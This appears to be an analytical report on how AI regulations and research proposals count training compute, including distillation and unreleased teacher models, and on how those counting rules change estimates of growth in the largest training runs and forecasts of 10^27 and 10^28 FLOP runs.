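Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, discarded outputs or teachers. A regulator might argue that generating the training data is part of the original training run, but that isn't the natural reading of either definition. Northfield's student is far below 10^26 whether or not that compute counts. On Epoch AI's median estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 isn't a frontier model in either state, but OpenAI would still be a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5.

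The California and New York laws cover unreleased teacher models, which the European rule seems to miss. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so its duties apply before release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan that covers the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. California has a similar quarterly requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis.

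A report on a particular model is due only when the developer deploys it, and New York's final text defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. Northfield would therefore never have to tell the public that the teacher existed, although it would have to manage the teacher's risks and report on them to the state. The New York State Senate's original bill also counted a developer's own use as deployment, except for development and testing.

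### Two proposals for closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos, writing while the executive order was still in force, looked for ways a developer could build a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They suggest counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%, and regulators could hardly track it, since one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

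They derive the 15% from published experiments in which loss varied by about 1% from run to run. A developer would need an improvement of about 2% to be confident that it was real. If loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.15, this takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4% more. The formula assumes that loss could fall all the way to zero. Allowing for a floor would raise the figure. The rule also creates a cliff. A model with 9×10^25 FLOP of pretraining would stay at 9×10^25 after 14% of fine-tuning but jump to 1.04×10^26 after 16%.

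For distillation, they propose two remedies. Regulators could cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, released or not. Or they could apply the tenfold allowance for distillation by lowering the threshold for students to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Under American law, the first remedy would cover Northfield's student, but the second would not, because the student's 8×10^24 FLOP is below the lowered threshold.

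Their third gap is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. In published experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They would lower the American threshold for such models to 5×10^25 or, more cautiously, to 2×10^25. The state laws have since closed part of this gap. Expansion looks like a "material modification", so the developer would have to count the compute from both rounds of training, but not the compute that expansion saved.

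Casper and colleagues would count much more. Their main principle is that a developer should count all the compute it uses on the way to the final system, including compute for teacher models and abandoned branches. One of their two exceptions is for open resources that the developer obtained for free, though regulators might still count those it had released itself in the previous six months or so. Without that condition, a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave the compute used to train it out of the total.

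The other exception is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often makes a model more capable too. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemized report that regulators could audit.

They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost. With only one of these, a developer could stay under it by switching between text written by models, which takes a lot of compute but little money, and text written by people, which costs money but takes no compute.

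Their main example of a hidden teacher is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-V3 partly learned from. They object that V3's widely quoted cost leaves out R1. But the extra training behind R1 cost only about a twentieth as much as V3, and R1 started from V3's base model, so adding R1's full training to V3's total would count V3's pretraining twice. Counting the teacher matters much more for a company like Northfield, whose teacher took 40 times as much compute to pretrain as the student.

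### Record-keeping and double counting

Pistillo and Villalobos answer the most obvious objection to these proposals, the cost of keeping records, by arguing that few companies would be affected. When they wrote, fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. They also reasoned that fine-tuning a model at the American threshold by more than 15% would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford. Distillation is cheaper, and they concede that the number of developers using it could grow. The number of large models is also hard to predict. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

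Casper and colleagues accept that detailed accounts would be a burden and could expose sensitive information if a regulator's files leaked. They would ease the burden by allowing reasonable estimates. The 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues propose would ease it more, because it removes the small items that are the most tedious to trace. The last fifth of the total is also rarely needed to decide whether a model is above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

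Double counting is less of a problem for a threshold than it looks, because the regulator checks each student model separately and never adds their totals together. But five similar models may need five sets of paperwork. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or families of models instead, but leave the details to others.

A more serious difficulty is deciding how much of a teacher's training compute to attribute to a student trained on data the teacher generated. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could work this out, even with complete records. Casper and colleagues avoid the question by counting all of the teacher's compute, which closes the loophole but overstates how much the student received.

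The table below applies each counting rule to Northfield's student. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, and "silent" means that the text doesn't mention the item.

| Computation | Amount | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student's RL, including its attempts | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
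| Teacher's text, kept | 0.5 | Yes | No | Silent | Yes |
| Teacher's text, discarded | 1.5 | Yes | No | Silent | Yes |
| Teacher's scoring | 1 | Probably | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| Abandoned RL run | 1 | No | No | Silent | Yes |
| Teacher's training | 240 | No | No | Silent | Yes |
| **Total for the student** | | **11** | **9** | **8** | **252** |

The state total excludes every item the laws don't address. The next table shows which of Northfield's two models would trigger duties. Casper and colleagues don't propose a threshold, so their row uses the American one.

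| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Is the student covered? | Is the private teacher covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 10^25 | Yes, narrowly | Apparently not |
| Erben and colleagues' count, EU threshold | 10^25 | No | Apparently not |
| California, and New York's final law | 10^26 | No | Yes |
| New York's first version | 10^26, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Yes | Yes |
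| Pistillo and Villalobos, student follows teacher | 10^26 for the teacher | Yes | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, lower threshold for students | 10^25 for the student | No | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues' count | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

### Why these rules suit a historical trend badly

Casper and colleagues' rule ranks Northfield's student above its teacher, as would any rule that counts all of a teacher's training compute toward its student. This hardly matters to a regulator, because both models are above the threshold and deserve attention, but a chart of the largest runs would wrongly show the student as a record.

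Regulators can also tolerate errors that would distort a trend. The Commission's 30% margin is reasonable because most models are far from the threshold. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, 30% is about two months of growth, which is enough to change which of two similar runs ranks as larger. A law may also apply as soon as a company plans or starts a run, so that officials have time to prepare, whereas a historian should wait until the company has done the computation, since the run may stop early or fail.

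Some of the legal conditions have nothing to do with the size of a run. Northfield can cut its student model's European compute total by almost a fifth by putting old data online, although the amount of computation done stays the same. New York's heavier duties depend on revenue, and the EU's depend on whether a model is for sale there. These conditions help decide who should have to do the paperwork, but one run can meet them while an identical run does not.

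The definitions also change. New York removed distillation from its definition three months after its governor signed the first version of the law, and the Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change with the technology. From 2027, a California agency must review the state's definitions every year. Anyone using a legal definition to measure a trend would have to choose one version and apply it to every model, including those as old as GPT-3, for which nobody recorded discarded synthetic data.

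The laws mostly don't force companies to publish their training compute, though publication might still have helped historians. A company that notifies the European Commission must report its estimate to two significant figures, but the Commission must protect business secrets. In New York, the public report on a new model must give its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law.

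## The growth rate under each counting rule

Two runs and the time between them give an annual growth rate:

growth per year = (later ÷ earlier)^(1/years)

OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, on March 14, 2023. xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5×10^26 FLOP, 2.32 years later. The ratio is 23.8, so the record grew by a factor of 23.8^(1/2.32) = 3.9 a year, just under the usual estimate of "four to five".

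Growth after Grok 4 looks much slower. If GPT-6 Astra took 10^27 FLOP, the record only doubled in 1.15 years, a growth rate of 1.8 times a year. To stay on trend, the largest run would have had to reach 2.5×10^27 to 3.2×10^27 FLOP by September 2026.

### The record under four rules

OpenAI's president spoke only of a "run" on more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, which left unclear whether the GPUs were used for pretraining or for all of the training. OpenAI research vice president Aidan Clark said before the launch that the company had used them for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The middle estimate of 9.1×10^26 FLOP therefore covers pretraining alone. Adding the same number of chip-hours for RL brings the total to 11.7×10^26 FLOP.

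The table below lists the compute used in each record run since GPT-4, in units of 10^26 FLOP. Each column adds something to the one before. The first two columns include only models on general sale.

| Run | Pretraining only | With RL | With unreleased models | With teachers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
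| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Ties with Grok 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Not counted | Not counted | 5 to 13 | 5 to 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Growth per year, GPT-4 to Astra | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Growth per year, xAI's record to Astra | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Counting RL raises the long-run rate only from 3.0 to 3.2, because RL's share of the total grew from negligible in GPT-4 to about a fifth of Astra's assumed total over three and a half years. Even if Astra's RL had used as many FLOP as its pretraining, the rate would be 3.6. The effect is also temporary, because the totals with and without RL grow at the same rate once RL's share stops rising.

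Counting unreleased models makes more difference, but only if the higher estimate for Mythos Preview is right. At 1.3×10^27 FLOP, Mythos Preview would have taken the record in February 2026, and growth from GPT-4 to that point would have been 4.0 times a year. Astra would then have narrowly missed the record. At 5×10^26 FLOP, Mythos Preview would only have tied with Grok 4, and growth over the same period would have been 2.9 times a year. If Claude Fable 5 shares Mythos Preview's base, that run also counts in the first two columns from June 2026.

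Claude 3.5 Opus, by contrast, can't change any rate in the table, however large its training run was. It would have held the record for part of 2024 at most, and each rate is calculated only from its two endpoints. It could only change how long the record appeared to go unbroken before Grok 3.

### Why teachers barely move the record

The last column repeats the one before it because none of these runs has a known teacher with a published compute figure. Even complete information might not change it much. If the ranking includes unreleased models, a large private teacher is already an entry, and adding its compute to the student's creates an entry that is larger only by what the student used. For Meta's Llama 4 models, this raises the top entry by 8%, from 5.2×10^25 FLOP for Behemoth to about 5.6×10^25 for Scout. That increase would raise a growth rate measured over one year from 4.0 to 4.3,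 and one measured over three and a half years from 3.2 to 3.3.

It would be different if each record model had learned from the previous record model. Suppose every run in such a chain is five times the size of its teacher. Adding up all the teachers gives

1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

times the newest model's own compute. Every total is 25% too high, but the growth rate is still fivefold.

Such a chain would partly hide a slowdown. If the next model's training run is only twice as large as its teacher's, its total is 2 + 1.25 = 3.25, compared with 1.25 for the teacher. The total grows 2.6 times, although the run itself only doubled.

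Teacher models matter much more if a ranking adds their compute to their students' but leaves out unreleased models. An unreleased teacher's compute then enters the record as part of its student's total when the student is released. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview to teach Claude Opus 4.7, as some people think, this rule would have put the Mythos run into the public record in April 2026, two months before Fable 5 did.

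### Comparing Grok 4 with Astra

The figure of 1.8 times a year comes from comparing Grok 4's total with a round number for Astra that may or may not include RL. Counting RL the same way for both models changes the growth rate, as does the choice of number format. Amounts are again in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Comparison | Grok 4 | Astra | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's total and Astra's pretraining (a mismatch) | 5.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
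| Grok 4's total and a round 10^27 | 5.0 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Both totals | 5.0 | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Pretraining only | 3.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Pretraining only, if half of Grok 4's total was RL | 2.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Both totals, if Astra used 8-bit arithmetic | 5.0 | 23.3 | 3.8 |

The 3.3 in the fifth row is hard to defend. It implies that Grok 4's pretraining used 2.5×10^26 FLOP, well below Grok 3's, although xAI's launch slide showed the two as equal. If both used 3.5×10^26 FLOP, pretraining compute grew 2.3 times a year from Grok 4 to Astra. Grok 3 reached that level nearly five months before Grok 4, so the pretraining record grew only 1.9 times a year from Grok 3 to Astra.

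The last row is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI hasn't said which number format it used. 8-bit arithmetic could bring the growth rate close to the old trend, though probably not up to 3.8, since utilization tends to be lower with it. Part of that growth would come from switching to faster, less precise operations.

### Starting points

The choice of starting run matters too. The next table counts RL and puts Astra at 11.7×10^26 FLOP.

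| Starting run | Growth per year to Grok 4 | Growth per year to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | | 2.1 |

Growth to Astra is slower than growth to Grok 4 from every starting model, so the choice of starting model doesn't explain the slowdown. An underestimate for Astra could still explain it.

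All of these intervals begin and end on the day of a new record, which overstates the growth rate. At the end of January 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was still the largest known run, and the record had grown 1.6 times a year since GPT-4. Grok 3 came out 17 days later and raised the figure to 4.3. The rate then falls until someone sets a new record. Growth from GPT-4 was 3.2 times a year on the day OpenAI announced Astra, but if no larger run had appeared by December 5, 2026, it had fallen to 2.9 by then.

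### How 10^27 can be both on trend and below it

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Substack analysis of Mythos Preview, used an early guess of 10^27 FLOP for the model's training compute and judged this roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend. But if the record had grown four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 1.4×10^27 to 1.7×10^27 FLOP by April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The same growth rate starting from GPT-4 gives 1.5×10^27 to 2.9×10^27 FLOP.

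Both judgments can be right, because Epoch AI fits its line to models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. The line runs through the middle of that group, and the record is at the top. When Grok 4 came out, the five largest models with an Epoch AI estimate were Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 (a speculative estimate) and Behemoth. Their geometric mean was 2.0×10^26 FLOP, about two fifths of Grok 4's compute. Fivefold annual growth from there gives:

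- 6.5×10^26 FLOP by April 2026, about two thirds of the early guess for Mythos Preview
- 1.3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, somewhat more than the round figure for Astra

A run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have been above the middle of the group in April and slightly below it in September. The real trend line's level will differ somewhat, because Epoch AI fits it to all such models since 2020. But the comparison shows how an ordinary member of the leading group could count as "on trend" while the record was falling behind.

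A lower trend may also be the fairer standard. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied growth in spending, about 2.6 times a year, by growth in computation per dollar, about 1.35 times, to get 3.5 times a year. This leaves out any increase in the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that the largest language models' training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which explains the difference between the two trends, since 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9.

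The record runs don't seem to have become much longer since GPT-4. GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days, according to SemiAnalysis data quoted by Transformer. Grok 3's pretraining probably took about three months, and the estimate for Astra uses 120 days. Growth of 3.5 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached 1.6×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra's 1.2×10^27 is about 70% of that, and the error in the estimate could easily explain the gap. The same growth rate from Grok 4 would have reached 2.1×10^27, so Astra's increase over its immediate predecessor still looks small.

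Longer runs can't support the fivefold trend forever. A developer that trains for too long misses out on better chips and methods, and Epoch AI calculated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. It expected the largest runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

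### What the date does to the rate

The effect of the choice of date on the growth rate is clearest for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic disclosed when its staff began using the model. The table gives annual growth from Grok 4's release to each of three dates, under three estimates of Mythos Preview's compute. The lower two estimates come from *My picture of the present in AI* and its comments, and the highest is the top of the plausible range.

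| Mythos Preview's compute (FLOP) | First internal use, February 24 | Announcement, April 7 | Release of Fable 5, June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3×10^27 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 2×10^27 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

A training run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP puts the industry on trend if it is dated to February, but well below trend if the same run is dated to June.

The February figure is misleading, however, because it measures from the day xAI released Grok 4 to the day Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. xAI's staff must also have had Grok 4 before its release. If they had it for 15 weeks, the same as Anthropic's delay between first internal use and the release of Fable 5, the rate is 2.8 whether it is measured between internal dates or release dates. If they had it for four weeks, the rate between internal dates is 3.9. That rate depends on the difference between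 the two companies' delays, and xAI hasn't disclosed its own.

Changing the date type for every model would therefore barely change the long-run trend, as long as delays stay about the same. If companies start holding models back longer, growth by release date will look slower than growth in training. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos-class models for safety reasons. OpenAI had to clear new safeguards before it could launch Astra. A late-August article excerpted in *GPT 6*, an outside tracker's timeline, reported that OpenAI's leaders would not estimate how this would affect the launch date.

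OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with mathematical results on August 1, 33 days before the launch. Using that date instead of the launch date raises the growth rate between Grok 4 and Astra only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.2 times a year.

Safety reviews can also delay the training itself. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI paused its largest planned run after rating Astra's cyber capabilities "Critical". Even a rule that includes unreleased models should not count that run until OpenAI has performed the computation.

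### What an error does to the rate

When growth is measured over one year, an estimate that is off by a factor of two makes the growth rate wrong by the same factor. A true rate of 4x per year could look like 2x, a serious slowdown, or 8x, an unprecedented acceleration. Over a longer interval of n years, the error in the annual rate shrinks to a factor of 2^(1/n).

| Interval | Years | Growth per year | If the last run was half as large | If it was twice as large |
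|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at fourfold growth | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4 to Astra | 1.15 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 to Astra | 3.47 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 to Astra | 6.27 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

An error of a factor of two is realistic. Estimates from benchmark scores are off by close to that much on average, and different assumptions about Astra's number format produce the same gap. If the estimates at both ends of an interval are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their ratio is typically off by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. Fourfold growth over one year could then look like anywhere from 1.5-fold to 11-fold growth.

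Revised estimates have already changed the growth rate. Poleg, who charts the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates, warns that recent figures can change. Epoch AI first estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, only slightly below Grok 4's, which implied growth of 1.2 times a year between the two models. It later lowered the Grok 3 estimate to 3.5×10^26 FLOP, which raised the implied growth to 2.5 times a year.

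Forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt cluster that could perform a run of 5×10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, in about 100 days. Starting from Grok 4, the record would reach that size in May 2028 if it grew fivefold a year, and in March 2033 if it grew 1.8-fold a year. The error range for the interval from Grok 4 to Astra covers nearly all the rates between those two, so that interval is a poor basis for a forecast. Over the longer intervals, the record appears to have grown about three- to fourfold a year.

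### Epoch AI's count of models above 10^26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP. Its median was 10 by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projection counted only models that a company had made public and that involved a new training run.

The published estimates cited so far support a much lower count:

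| Rule | By the end of 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 | 5, with Fable 5 and Astra |
| With RL, counting every named model | 4, with Grok 4 | 6 |
| With unreleased models | 4 to 6, depending on Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus | 6 to 8 |
| With teachers added | The same, plus any student of a model above 10^26 | Unknown |

Fable 5 represents the Mythos run here, assuming that the two share a base model. Including teachers hardly affects the record, but it could greatly increase this count, because a single teacher above the threshold would cause all its students to be counted too.

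Five to eight models is below even the conservative scenario, but that doesn't refute the projection, because the tally leaves out every model without a usable estimate, including GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP had no figure for eight of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Revised estimates can also easily change the count. The list had only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, until Epoch AI more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5. Whether Opus 4 exceeds 10^26 is itself uncertain, since Epoch AI put it at 1.5×10^26 but thought it could be as low as 5×10^25.

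A shortage of hardware can't explain the low count. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty such runs total 4.2×10^26 FLOP, so in December 2025 one data center had the capacity to train four models above the threshold each month.

The projection may instead have assumed that the largest run would be too large. In its median scenario, training compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year. It also assumed that the number of new models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would grow 11% a year and reach 11 a year by 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. If the largest run of 2026 took 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of that is the 10^26 threshold, and the projection's assumptions would give about seven new models above it that year, not 20. The count is partly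 a test of how fast the largest run grew, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about Astra and Mythos Preview.

A checkable version would need a fixed list, a date and a rule for counting models that share a base. One example is "On January 1, 2027, Epoch AI's public database will list at least 20 models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, counting models on the same base once." What developers disclose would still affect the outcome, but everyone could agree on the number.

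### Forecasts of the first run above 10^27

Epoch AI also projected that the first models above 10^27 FLOP would appear about a year after the first above 10^26. Grok 3 was the first above 10^26, in February 2025, so the projection implied a model above 10^27 in early 2026. Josh You had forecast that no pretraining run would be that large until 2027.

The two forecasts seem incompatible because they follow different counting rules. Epoch AI's totals include post-training, while You's forecast covered only pretraining. If the middle estimates for Astra are correct (9.1×10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 11.7×10^26 FLOP in total), You was right, and Epoch AI was right about the year but several months early. If unreleased models count and the higher estimate for Mythos Preview is correct, Epoch AI's timing was almost exact, and You was wrong by about a year.

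RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and its rules settle most of these points in advance. The organizers use the developer's statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence label. If Epoch AI no longer publishes estimates, they consult other experts. The model's publication date must be May 31, 2027 or earlier, so a model that stays secret can't count.

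| Rule | Has a run passed 10^27 FLOP by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Narrowly no at the middle estimate for Astra |
| With RL | Yes at the middle estimate for Astra |
| With unreleased models | Yes, through Astra or possibly Mythos Preview |
| With teachers added | Yes, by a wider margin if Astra had a large teacher |

None of these answers would settle RAND's question, because they don't come from a developer or directly from Epoch AI. The New York Times figure for Astra relied on Epoch AI's work but falls just short of the threshold. Even if the record grew only 1.8 times a year, it would go from 9×10^26 in September to more than 10^27 about two months later. The answer now depends more on whether anyone publishes a figure for such a model than on whether a company can train one.

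The question's wording would be tighter if it specified whether RL counts, including the model's own attempts, instead of leaving this to Epoch AI's practice, and if it required more certainty. Currently, a "speculative" estimate of 1.01×10^27 would resolve the question as yes, although the true figure could be 30 times lower. Requiring the whole 90% interval to lie above 10^27 would avoid this, but even a "confident" estimate would then have to reach about 3×10^27.

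### The next threshold

The first run above 10^28 FLOP should be a clearer test, because that threshold is further from any current estimate. Epoch AI expected such a run in 2027 in its aggressive scenario, 2028 in its median scenario and 2029 in its conservative scenario. To reach 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, the record would have to grow about 5x a year from Astra's total compute, or 6x a year from its pretraining compute alone. At the recent growth rate of 2.1x a year, total compute would reach the threshold in August 2029. Pretraining compute alone, growing 1.9x a year, would reach it in the summer of 2030.

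The chips should be available sooner. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7×10^27 FLOP a month. At that rate, the site could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in a little over two months. The capacity of the largest site would have grown about 3.2 times a year since December 2025, the same rate as the record from GPT-4 to Astra. Satellite images and permits can help confirm the site's capacity, but only the company can say whether it uses the whole site for one run.
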